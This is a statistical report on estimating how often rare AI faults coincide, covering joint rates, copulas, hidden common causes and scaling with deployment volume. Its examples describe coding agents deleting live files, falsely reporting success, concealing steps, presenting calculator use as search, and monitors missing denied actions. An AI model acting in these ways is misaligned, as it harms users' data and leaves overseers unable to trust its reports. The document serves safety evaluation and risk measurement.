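# Rare Combined Failures Across Many Samples and Variants of an AI Model

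## Rare failures, trials and model variants

A combined failure occurs when two or more rare faults happen together in one piece of an AI model's work. Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands without a person approving each step, to delete old test data. The agent deletes the wrong folder, then reports that the clean-up succeeded. A second model, which monitors the agent's actions and is meant to raise an alarm at dangerous ones, raises none. An honest report or an alarm would have let someone restore the folder from a backup the same afternoon. Without either, the loss can go unnoticed until the backup has expired.

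Only the first part of this happened in one real incident. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who gave Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, eleven repair jobs on copies of some software. Ten went smoothly. In the last, the agent had to clear out a test environment with 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but pointed to the developer's live files. The agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It then told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, so the developer knew about the damage.

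Separate figures for two faults are not enough to determine how often a model commits both at once. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (a system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests), Anthropic wrote that reckless and destructive actions had fallen substantially, and that the model was much less prone than any earlier one to leave flawed code unreported. These findings don't give the share of destructive actions that the model also failed to report. Similarly, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, OpenAI dropped the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, a model that strayed too often from its instructions and did not always disclose the steps it took. The undisclosed steps may or may not have been the ones in which it strayed, and stating that question precisely takes some elementary probability.

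### Counting failures

A trial is one chance for a failure to occur. It can be an output (one response or completed task), an input (one prompt or request) or a model variant (one of many models with a common origin). Any failure rate needs its unit stated. A rate of one in a thousand outputs is different from a rate of one in a thousand inputs, because a model can produce any number of outputs from the same input.

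In this example, an agent produces one output for each of 10,000 tasks. The invented counts below group the outputs by whether the agent deleted the wrong files and whether it falsely reported success on any part of the task.

| | False report | No false report | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong files deleted | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| No wrong files deleted | 150 | 9,750 | 9,900 |
| All tasks | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

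The marginal rate of a property is how often it occurs, regardless of other properties. Here it is 1% for wrong deletions and 2% for false reports. The joint rate is how often both occur in the same trial, which is 50 tasks in 10,000, or 0.5%. The conditional probability of a false report given a wrong deletion is the share of the 100 tasks with a wrong deletion that also have a false report, which is 50%. In symbols, with A for a wrong deletion and B for a false report, P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A). The order matters, because the probability of a wrong deletion given a false report is 50 out of 200, or 25%.

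Two properties are independent if the presence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, so that P(B | A) = P(B). The joint rate equals the product of the marginal rates only if the properties are independent. Here the product is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or two tasks in 10,000, but the table shows 50, which is 25 times as many. The marginal rates alone allow any joint count from zero to 100. Rare faults in AI models often share causes, which is a reason not to multiply their marginal rates by default.

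A monitor passes nearly every task, because nearly every task contains nothing to catch. The rare property is a pass on a task that should have triggered an alarm, which is naturally stated as a conditional probability. If the monitor passes 10% of the tasks that have both a wrong deletion and a false report, the rate of the full combined failure is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or five tasks in 10,000. This product doesn't assume independence, because each factor is conditional on the earlier ones, but the monitor's miss rate has to be the rate for tasks with both failures. If the monitor reads the agent's report along with its actions, a miss rate measured on deletions that the agent openly admitted could be much too low for deletions that it denied.

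Monitors also distort the marginal rates that developers publish. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that certain actions the model took to finish the user's task occurred in under 0.01% of monitored completions. Such a rate includes only what the monitoring noticed, so it leaves out the failures it missed, which are the ones that make up a combined failure.

A joint rate exists for at least one real behaviour. Some of OpenAI's GPT-5 models used a web browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls calculator hacking. The paper behind that announcement, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 assistant turns in real use of GPT-5.4. This figure counts individual responses in which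 the misused tool and the misleading presentation occur together. The second presumably almost always accompanies the first, since a call to a search tool looks like a search whatever the model uses it for. Multiplying their separate rates would therefore greatly underestimate the joint rate.

### Where chance enters

Chance decides which input arrives, which output the model produces from it, and which variant is running at the time.

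Different users send different inputs, so a failure rate can change a good deal depending on which inputs it is measured on. Williams and colleagues' figures, for example, come from ChatGPT conversations whose users allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded enterprise customers, outside software that calls the models directly, the coding product Codex and any conversation with a file attached. A coding agent working on a company's servers gets quite different inputs from the ones they measured.

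A language model can produce different outputs from the same input. It writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and normally draws each at random from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary, given everything written so far. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that even GPT-2 Small, a little model by current standards with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10^47 possible outputs of ten tokens. An agent that works for an hour writes many thousands of tokens. In some possible continuations of a harmless request, the agent may delete a production database, and the risk depends on how much probability the model assigns to such continuations.

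Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this quantity the elicitation probability: the probability that one fixed input draws a given behaviour from the model when an output is sampled. For an input x and a behaviour B,

p(x) = the probability that an output o, sampled from the model given x, has B(o) = 1,

where B(o) is 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The behaviour may itself be a combination, such as "deletes wrong files and reports success", in which case p(x) is a joint rate for that one input. A single output gives only a yes or a no. Sampling many outputs from the same input gives an estimate of p(x), and Jones and colleagues found that many inputs which seem to do nothing have a small elicitation probability, below 0.01, but not a zero one.

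Two models can have the same failure rate but very different elicitation probabilities. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common inputs. The first model has an elicitation probability of 0.001 on every input, while the second always fails on one input and never fails on the others. Averaged over inputs, both fail in one output per thousand. A user who sends the first model any one input 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Repeating an input to the second model doesn't change the chance of seeing a failure, because the bad input fails on the first attempt and the others never fail. A developer who finds the bad input can fix the second model by blocking it, but blocking one input would not fix the first model, which can fail on all of them.

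Model variants are the remaining source of chance. Training starts from random weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and feeds in the data in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so two runs with the same data and code but different seeds produce different models. Pretraining on a huge body of text is followed by post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and each stage can have its own seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) took base models from different pretraining runs and gave each the same safety post-training under two seeds, producing 150 models to compare. A developer can also create variants by copying a model near the end of a single run and training the copies on different text for the rest of it.

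Other variants come from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. If one firm adapts a model to insurance claims and another adapts it to legal drafting, each firm has its own variant. The method that takes the least computation is to add a small random number to each weight, without further training. Yang and colleagues instead search for weight changes that make a chosen failure more common, so that they can measure that failure in the original model. Models made this way would be a poor guide to how ordinary variants differ.

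The overall failure rate is an average over the three sources of chance. Let p_v(x) be the elicitation probability of variant v on input x. Averaging p_v(x) over the inputs gives the rate for one variant, and averaging those rates over the variants gives the rate for a randomly chosen one. Researchers often fix some of these sources to study the others. Yang and colleagues fix the model and the input and let only the output vary. They contrast this with earlier work by Wu and Hilton, who let the input vary but always took the model's most probable next token, which made the output deterministic for a given input. Williams and colleagues take real conversations from an older model, remove its last response and have a new model write another. The inputs stay the same, so any difference in failure rates beyond sampling noise comes from the change of model or from differences between the test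 environment and real use.

### Three events that are easy to confuse

In this report, a combined failure is one whose properties all occur in the same trial. For example, an agent deletes the wrong files during a task and also reports success.

A set of variants can produce the same two faults without any combined failure. Suppose 1,000 variants each do one task, with a 1% chance of deleting the wrong files and an independent 2% chance of making a false report. The chance that at least one variant deletes the wrong files and at least one, possibly a different one, makes a false report is above 99.9%. The chance that at least one variant does both is about 18%. A statement such as "across our fine-tuned models we saw wrong deletions and false reports" describes the first outcome, but a hurried reader could easily think it describes the second. Failures scattered across variants still matter,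 for instance to a company that hosts all of them and is responsible for each.

The co-failure rate is the fraction of inputs on which every variant fails. It involves only one property, and it matters when somebody uses one model to back up or check another. When three variants each fail on 1% of inputs, all three fail together on one input in a million if their failures are independent, and on one in a hundred if they fail on exactly the same inputs. Adding the two extra models may therefore reduce the failure rate ten-thousandfold or not at all, even though the individual failure rates are the same in both cases.

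A variant may fail on some outputs for an input and not on others, so "fails on an input" also needs a definition. One convention draws a single output from each variant. Another counts an input as a failure when its elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as one half. Jones and colleagues use both kinds of measure for different purposes. The two can give quite different co-failure rates for the same models, especially when most elicitation probabilities are small.

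### The gap between evaluation and deployment

Developers test a model to decide whether to release it, so testing has to finish before release. Each test output also takes computing time to generate, and a person or another model then has to judge it. Jones and colleagues say that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a trick for bypassing a model's refusals that fails in thousands of attempts during an evaluation but works after perhaps a million in deployment.

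Use has grown since Jones and colleagues wrote. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported about 22 billion tokens a minute passing through the interfaces that other software uses to call its models. One quarter later, chief executive Sundar Pichai put the figure at nearly 32 billion, or some 46 trillion tokens a day, in a statement reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). Google's figure does not count requests, but if an average request used 10,000 tokens, including input, the daily total would be about 4.6 billion requests. An evaluation of 1,000 requests would equal roughly two hundredths of a second of that traffic. A failure with a probability of one in a billion per request, the sort of figure Yang and colleagues have in mind, would happen four or five times a day.

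Much larger evaluations exist, but they are still too small to catch the rarest failures reliably. OpenAI's study of replayed conversations analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and notes that a run of a million samples would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Such a run has about a 10% chance of containing even one case, while a billion conversations would contain about a hundred.

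A large number of outputs can also make an evaluation look more thorough than it is. A test that samples 100 outputs for each of 1,000 inputs produces 100,000 outputs, yet it covers only 1,000 inputs and one variant. The extra outputs improve the estimates of those inputs' elicitation probabilities, but they cannot show how the model responds to untested inputs or how the next fine-tuned version will behave.

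The shortage is worse for combined failures. Suppose wrong deletions and false reports each occur in one output per 10,000, and an evaluation samples 10,000 outputs. It will probably find one or two cases of one fault or the other. If the faults are independent, their joint rate is one in 100 million, and a billion outputs in deployment will contain about ten combined failures. If half of all wrong deletions come with a false report, the joint rate is one in 20,000, and the same deployment will contain about 50,000. Even then, the evaluation has a 61% chance of finding no combined failures, so finding none is only weak evidence about whether deployment will produce ten or 50,000.

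## How often rare properties occur together

The product rule for two independent properties extends to any number of them. If k properties are independent and have marginal rates p₁, p₂, …, pₖ, then

P(all k occur) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

Three or more properties are independent only if the probability of each one is the same whatever combination of the others occurs.

A former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on estimating very small probabilities, gave an example of how much depends on assuming independence. Suppose an AI behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind all at once. In a test of 10,000 prompts, each property appears twice, so each marginal rate is about 2 in 10,000 and the product of the three is about 8 in a trillion. But people who write extremely unkind prompts may well be more likely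 to write untrue ones. If the three properties always appear in the same prompts, the joint rate is about 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times the product. A model that receives a billion prompts a day would get one such prompt about every four months if the properties were independent, and about 200,000 a day if they always occurred together.

Multiplying also magnifies errors in the marginal rates. An estimate based on two observed cases could easily be half the true rate, and if all three estimates are that low, their product is too low by a factor of eight.

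### What the marginal rates allow

Without any assumption about how the properties are related, the marginal rates imply only the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ P(all k occur) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₖ.

The upper bound holds because the properties can't all occur together more often than the rarest one occurs. The lower bound is above zero only when the rates are high enough to force an overlap. Two properties with rates of 70% and 80%, for instance, must occur together in at least 50% of trials. Rare properties can occur without ever coinciding, so their lower bound is zero. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a paper on the reliability of systems built from several AI agents, proves that properties with the given marginal rates can reach either bound. A narrower range therefore requires more information than the marginal rates.

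For two properties, the correlation is enough. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the formula for two steps of an agent's task, and it applies equally to two failures:

P(A and B) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation, which is zero if the properties are independent. If both have the same marginal rate p, the probability of B given A is p + ρ(1 − p). For very rare properties this is close to p + ρ, so even a tiny correlation matters. At a marginal rate of 0.1%, a correlation of 0.001 doubles the joint rate, and a correlation of 0.1, which most people would call weak, makes it about 100 times as high.

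### A hidden common cause

A common cause is a condition that raises the chance of several properties at once. Suppose a coding agent produces one output per task, and each output can have three faults: the agent deletes the wrong files, falsely reports success, or leaves commands out of its log. One task in 10,000 has a hidden condition, such as being so long that the agent loses track of its earlier instructions and results. Each fault has a 50% chance of occurring in tasks with the condition and a 0.095% chance in all others. Within each of these two groups of tasks, the faults occur independently.

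Each marginal rate is then 0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × 0.00095, or about 0.1%, and the correlation between any two faults is only about 0.025. In a million tasks, the hidden condition is present in about 100, and 12 or 13 of those have all three faults. The remaining 999,900 tasks contribute fewer than 0.001 cases on average. If the faults were independent, the joint rate would be the product of the marginal rates, or one in a billion. With the common cause it is about 12.5 in a million, which is about 12,500 times as high.

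The condition is hard to notice by studying one fault at a time. It accounts for practically all the combined failures but only 5% of wrong deletions, so a developer who reviewed 20 wrong deletions would find about one that it caused.

The condition's effect on the joint rate also depends on how concentrated the condition is. In each of the first three rows below, the condition adds 0.005 percentage points to every marginal rate, and each fault has a 0.095% chance in tasks without the condition. All the marginal rates are about 0.1%.

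| Tasks with the hidden condition | Chance of each fault under it | Correlation between two faults | Tasks with all three faults, per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 100% | 0.050 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.025 | 12,500 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 10% | 0.005 | 500 |
| None (independent faults) | – | 0 | 1 |

If the condition occurs in a fraction q of trials and gives each of k faults a chance r, it adds q × r to each marginal rate and q × rᵏ to the joint rate. Among conditions that add the same amount to the marginal rates, the most dangerous is therefore one that is very rare but nearly always causes every fault.

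Difficult inputs are one reason failures occur together. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, had six language models classify network traffic and then identify the variant of each attack. A step failed if it returned a set of labels that left out the correct one. The correlation between failures at the two steps averaged 0.30 but was close to zero on one of the two datasets. Using different models for the two steps did not materially change the correlation, so Li attributes it to inputs that are hard at both steps.

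Two properties can also be dependent because of how they are defined. In an earlier version of Li's experiment, the label at the second step was another name for the label at the first in all 20,958 samples, so failures at the two steps coincided almost by construction. Before looking for a hidden cause, it is worth checking whether two properties are partly the same property under different names.

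### Three properties can be related when no two are

Correlations between pairs do not determine how often three properties occur together. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and property A occurs if the first lands heads, B if the second does, and C if exactly one of them does. The four equally likely results are no properties, A and B, A and C, and B and C. Every property has a marginal rate of 1/2 and every pair has a joint rate of 1/4, so each pair is independent, yet all three properties never occur together.

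If C instead makes the total odd, the possible results are A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three, again with probability 1/4 each. The marginal rates and pairwise joint rates haven't changed, but the three-way joint rate is now 1/4, compared with 1/8 for three fully independent coins. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, trace one of the earliest examples of this kind to the mathematician Sergei Bernstein.

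Rare properties leave even more room for this. Li derives the exact range of three-way rates that given marginal and pairwise rates allow. If each marginal rate is 0.1% and every pair is independent, the three-way rate can be anything from zero to one in a million, which is 1,000 times the product of the three marginal rates. In the coding-agent example, each pair of faults occurs in about 26 tasks per million. A developer who knew this exactly could conclude only that all three faults occur together in somewhere from zero to 26 tasks per million. To find the true figure of 12.5, the developer would have to know about the hidden condition or count the tasks with all three faults.

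### Dependence between extreme scores

Many properties are defined by a cut-off on a score. For example, an output may count as harmful if a grading model rates it above 9 out of 10. Ordinary outputs provide plenty of scores, so one can fit a statistical model to them and extrapolate to the extremes. But the result depends heavily on the statistical model's assumptions about how often extreme scores occur together.

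A copula describes the dependence between scores separately from the distribution of each score. To obtain it, one replaces every score with its percentile rank, a number between 0 and 1, and takes the joint distribution of the ranks. For two ranks U₁ and U₂, the upper tail dependence coefficient is

λ = the limit, as u approaches 1, of P(U₂ > u | U₁ > u).

Suppose two scores each measure a rare property. As the cut-off for "extreme" rises without limit, the chance that the second score is extreme given that the first is approaches a value called λ. If λ is above zero, the scores have tail dependence.

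The Gaussian copula, which takes its dependence from correlated normal variables, has λ = 0 unless the correlation is perfect. Changing the distributions of the individual scores does not change λ, as *On heavy-tailed risks under Gaussian copula* (2023) notes. But convergence to this limit is slow. The figures below are for a correlation of 0.5.

| Cut-off for both scores | Chance that the second score passes, given that the first does | Joint rate compared with independence |
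|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 32% | 3.2 times |
| Top 1% | 13% | 13 times |
| Top 0.1% | 5.4% | 54 times |
| Top 0.01% | 2.3% | 230 times |

The chance falls because a normally distributed score that passes a high cut-off usually passes it only slightly. The second score is on average only half as many standard deviations above its mean as the first, and independent noise has to make up the rest. To reach the top 0.1%, the noise has to be about 1.8 of its own standard deviations above average, and to reach the top 0.01%, about 2.1. The noise required keeps growing as the cut-off rises, so the chance shrinks towards zero.

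*Some Remarks on T-copulas* (2010) considers two scores, where the second is a multiple of the first plus independent noise. It computes their correlation using only cases where the first score passes a cut-off. As the cut-off rises, this correlation tends to zero if the first score and the noise are normal, but to one if both have power-law tails, because their extreme values often exceed a cut-off by a wide margin.

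A lack of tail dependence does not mean that extreme scores are independent, as *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* warns. The last column of the table above shows how much the two can differ. Basketball statistics follow the same pattern at moderate cut-offs. *Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics* (2026) fitted a Gaussian copula to points, rebounds and assists, and found that the joint rate of high values, relative to the rate expected under independence, rose with the cut-offs for points and rebounds.

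Even so, a Gaussian copula can give a joint rate that is much too low. The Student t copula, a common alternative, has tail dependence. According to the formula in *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012),

λ = 2 T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where ν is the number of degrees of freedom, which is lower for heavier tails, and T is the cumulative distribution function of a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, λ is about 25%. At the top 0.01%, this copula gives roughly eleven times as many joint extremes as a Gaussian copula with the same ρ. One way to generate its scores is to draw two correlated normal variables and multiply both by the same random factor. An unusually large factor can make both scores extreme, so it acts as a common cause.

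The best-known warning comes from finance. After the crisis of 2007–2008, Donnelly and Embrechts (2010), in *The Devil Is in the Tails*, examined the drawbacks of using the Gaussian copula to price credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016), in *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited*, checked whether the usual measures, which compare scores at equal percentiles, understate the Gaussian copula's tail dependence. They proved that the measures don't, and see this as a further reason to switch to copulas with more tail dependence.

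More data of the same kind won't necessarily show that a copula was badly chosen. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct a case with three agents, each of which succeeds 60% of the time, while any two both succeed 46.5% of the time. A Gaussian copula fitted to these rates implies that all three fail in about 20% of trials. Another joint distribution has exactly the same individual and pairwise rates, but all three fail in 27%. If the second distribution is the true one, more data on single agents and pairs would only narrow the Gaussian copula's confidence interval around about 20%.

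### When all parts fail and when any part fails

Positive dependence between failures makes a system with backups more likely to fail, because such a system fails only when all its parts fail. It can also make it less likely that any part fails at all, so a chain in which every step must work can become more reliable.

For two parts, the reason is simple arithmetic:

P(at least one fails) = p₁ + p₂ − P(both fail).

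The marginal rates determine the average number of failures per trial. If more of those failures occur in the same trials, fewer trials have any failure.

Li states the general theorem for failures that are associated. Association means that any two quantities that never decrease when a further part fails have a covariance of zero or more. Under this condition,

P(all fail) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, and

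P(at least one fails) ≤ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ).

Li gives an example of two steps that each fail 5% of the time, using the average correlation from the network-traffic experiment. The correlation lowers the chance that at least one step fails from 9.75% under independence to 8.33%, a relative drop of 15%. It raises the chance that both fail from 0.25% to 1.67%, which is 6.7 times as high.

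The two effects differ much more in size when the faults are rarer. In the coding-agent example, the hidden condition lowers the share of tasks with at least one fault by only about 2%, from 2,997 to 2,935 per million, but makes tasks with all three faults 12,500 times as common. The rate of "at least one" always lies between the largest individual fault rate and the sum of all the fault rates, so dependence can't change it much. A dashboard that tracks tasks with any fault would therefore show a slight improvement from a condition that causes nearly all the combined failures.

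The theorem needs more than positive correlation between every pair. Li gives two distributions for three parts that each fail half the time, with a correlation of 0.08 between every pair. The chance of at least one failure is 73% in one and 96% in the other, compared with 87.5% under independence. The 73% case also breaks the usual rule for backups, since all three parts fail in only 4% of trials, compared with 12.5% under independence. A common cause like the one in the coding-agent example produces the association the theorem requires, because the condition raises the chance of every fault and the faults are otherwise independent.

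Multiplying the success rates of the steps in a chain tends to underestimate the chance that every step succeeds. Lin and colleagues found this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where the product of an agent's per-step success rates was lower than its actual chance of getting through more than a few steps without a failure. With backups, multiplying failure rates underestimates the chance that all of them fail together. Copies of the same model are a common choice of backup, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found strong positive dependence between them.

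### Properties that exclude each other

Some properties make each other less likely. An agent that stops before running its first command can't delete the wrong files in the same task, so the joint rate of these two faults is zero, however common each one is. Lin and colleagues give a similar example in which a single flip of a fair coin decides two steps of a task. The first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, so each succeeds half the time. The product rule gives a joint success rate of one quarter, but the two steps never succeed together.

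Weaker negative dependence can also make joint failures much rarer. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) used a Gaussian copula to model safety and security failures in connected and automated vehicles. In one setting, a correlation parameter of −0.65 cut the probability of both failures occurring together by more than 90% compared with independence, while a parameter of 0.65 more than doubled it.

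Ordinary correlations are a poor way to detect mutual exclusion between rare faults. Two faults that each occur in 0.1% of outputs and never coincide have a correlation of only about −0.001. If they were independent, a million outputs would contain one joint case on average, with a 37% chance of none. The evidence therefore usually has to come from knowing how the system works, as with the agent that never ran a command.

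Common properties also can't all be mutually exclusive if their rates add up to more than 100%. *A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes* (2026) gives the example of three properties that each occur half the time. Any two can be perfect opposites, but all three pairs can't be, because the rates add up to 150% and some properties have to overlap. Three rare faults at 0.1% each can all be mutually exclusive, because their rates add up to only 0.3%. In that case, 0.3% of trials have at least one fault, which is the highest share the marginal rates allow.

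A developer can sometimes build negative dependence into a safeguard. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of all wrong deletions but only 1% of those that affect more than 10,000 files, because large deletions are easier to spot. If 5% of wrong deletions are that large, the product rule predicts that 0.5% of wrong deletions are both large and missed. The true figure is 0.05%, a tenth of that.

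## How the chance of a combined failure grows with the number of trials

The chance of at least one combined failure in many trials follows most easily from the chance of none. If the joint rate is q, each trial avoids a combined failure with probability 1 − q. If the trials are independent and all have the same joint rate, n of them avoid one with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so

P(at least one in n trials) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

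When nq is small, this probability is close to nq, so it grows almost linearly with n. It never exceeds nq and falls short of it by at most (nq)²/2. At a joint rate of one in a million outputs, 1,000 outputs have a 0.1% chance of containing a combined failure and 100,000 have a 9.5% chance. A million outputs have a 63% chance rather than 100% because some sets of a million contain several failures and others contain none. The expected number of failures still grows linearly, so *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure probability by the expected number of queries to predict how many failures a deployment will produce.

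The number of failures approximately follows a Poisson distribution. With λ = nq as the expected number,

P(exactly j failures) ≈ e^(−λ) λʲ / j!.

At λ = 3, there is a 5% chance of no failures, a 15% chance of one, a 22% chance of two and a 58% chance of three or more. The joint rate can differ between trials. If the trials are independent, λ is the sum of their rates, and a bound in *Exchangeable pairs and Poisson approximation* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Meckes, 2005) implies that the error in any of these probabilities is at most the largest single rate. If no trial has a joint rate above one in 1,000, the approximation is accurate to within 0.1 percentage points, however many trials there are.

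For a 95% chance of at least one failure, the chance of none must be e^(−λ) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 3 and n ≈ 3/q. Conversely, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on q is about 3/n. Each additional independent property with a 0.1% rate divides q by 1,000, so 1,000 times as many trials are needed. The last column below uses the earlier estimate of 4.6 billion requests a day through Google's interfaces and assumes one output per request.

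| Independent properties, each at 0.1% | Joint rate | Outputs for a 95% chance of one combined failure | Time at 4.6 billion outputs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a thousand | 3,000 | Under a second |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 3 million | About a minute |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 16 hours |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 1.8 years |
| 5 | 1 in a quadrillion | 3 quadrillion | About 1,800 years |

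Dependence between faults can greatly shorten these times. In the coding agent with the hidden condition, each of the three faults also occurred in 0.1% of outputs, but all three occurred together in 12.5 outputs per million. At that rate, 240,000 outputs are enough, which the same traffic produces in about five seconds.

### One named combination and any combination

The table covers properties chosen in advance. A developer who watches for many properties will see some combination far sooner. Forty properties form 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 different triples. If the properties are independent and each occurs in 0.1% of outputs, a particular triple should appear 0.001 times on average in a million outputs. All the triples together should appear about 10 times, and the chance of seeing at least one is above 99.9%. The same million outputs should contain about 780 pairs, but only 0.09 sets of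 four.

Triples that share a property are not independent, so the Poisson approximation needs justification. Chatterjee and colleagues show that it still works when the dependence is weak. In a shuffled pack, for example, the number of cards that end up in their original positions approximately follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, even though each card's position restricts where the others can be.

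The number of triples grows roughly with the cube of the number of properties, so 80 properties form 82,160 triples, about eight times as many as 40. People tend to underestimate such growth. *Math Explains Likely Long Shots, Miracles and Winning the Lottery* (Hand, 2014) illustrates it with the birthday problem. In a room of 23 people, the probability that a given person shares a birthday with any of the other 22 is about 6%. But the room contains 253 pairs, and the probability that at least one pair shares a birthday is 51%.

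Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller made this distinction central to the study of coincidences in a 1989 paper. Their "law of truly large numbers", quoted in Singal (2004), *Coincidences*, states that any outrageous thing is likely to happen in a large enough sample. A coincidence that happens to one person in a million each day should happen 250 times a day in a country of 250 million. They also discuss a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice, which a newspaper called a "1 in 17 trillion" long shot. That figure is the probability that somebody who buys one ticket in each of two particular lotteries wins both. Stephen Samuels and George McCabe instead calculated the chance that someone, somewhere in the United States, would win twice, and found that it was better than even over seven years.

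The chance of a coincidence depends heavily on which events would have counted as one. In September 2009 the Bulgarian lottery drew the same six numbers twice within four days. Hand calculates that one such lottery needs only 4,404 draws, or less than 43 years at two a week, for an even chance that at least two draws match. But the Bulgarian match came in consecutive draws, and the chance of that happening in 4,404 draws is only about 0.03%. The number of lotteries in the world therefore has to explain most of the coincidence.

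An incident report on an AI model makes the same mistake if it multiplies the rates of three rare faults that occurred together and reports a one-in-a-billion event, because thousands of other triples would have struck an investigator just as much. But attributing the incident to chance can also be a mistake. *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning* argues that a coincidence signals that an unknown causal mechanism may be at work. Repeats help distinguish chance from a common cause. In the example of 40 independent properties, the chance that any of the 9,880 triples appears twice in a million outputs is at most about 0.5%. A second appearance of the same triple is therefore good evidence of a common cause, even if nobody named the triple in advance.

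### Traits spread across variants

The formula also applies to the earlier case of faults scattered across model variants. If two traits each occur independently in 1% of variants, there is a 99.99% chance that both appear somewhere in a set of 1,000, though not necessarily in the same variant. The chance that at least one variant has both is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%, and it would take about 30,000 variants to raise that chance to 95%.

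Variants with a common origin may not acquire traits independently, so the similarity of their failures has to be measured. Suppose each of the 1,000 variants has a 0.5% chance of having been fine-tuned on the same flawed data, which always produces both traits. Suppose also that the traits otherwise arise separately, often enough to keep each at 1% overall. The chance that at least one variant has both is then over 99%. These probabilities are for variants rather than incidents, and a single variant with both traits could produce combined failures in thousands of its outputs.

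### Unequal elicitation probabilities

Some inputs are much more likely than others to cause a given failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared harmful queries with 25 rewordings and found that rewording could change the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. Some details of an input also affect the chance of failure much more than others. In the mathematics problems of *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), failures were spread roughly evenly over different names, drinks and locations, but for some numerical parameters they were concentrated at a few values.

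Such differences do not affect the growth curve if every trial draws a new input at random and samples one output. The joint rate q is then the average elicitation probability of the combination, and the original formula holds. For a known list of inputs with elicitation probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is what Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

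Suppose one input has an elicitation probability of 50% and 999 others have 0.01% each. The aggregate risk is 55%, and blocking the 50% input reduces it to 9.5%. This is why Jones and colleagues concentrate on the largest elicitation probabilities, which they forecast with extreme value theory. But small probabilities also add up, so a deployment with 100,000 inputs at 0.01% each is almost certain to produce a failure.

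The curve changes when the same inputs are used repeatedly. For an input with elicitation probability p, the chance of at least one failure in k outputs is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p varies between inputs, the average of this chance is lower than the chance calculated from the average p. The outer columns of the table show the two models compared earlier, which both fail in one output per thousand. The middle column adds a population of inputs with the same average p, but with values that follow a beta distribution so skewed that half of them are below about six in a million.

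| Outputs from one randomly chosen input | All inputs at 0.1% | Skewed (beta, α = 0.1) | One input in 1,000 always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 21% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 60% | 0.1% |

With equal probabilities, about 3,000 outputs give a 95% chance of a failure. In the skewed population it takes about a quadrillion.

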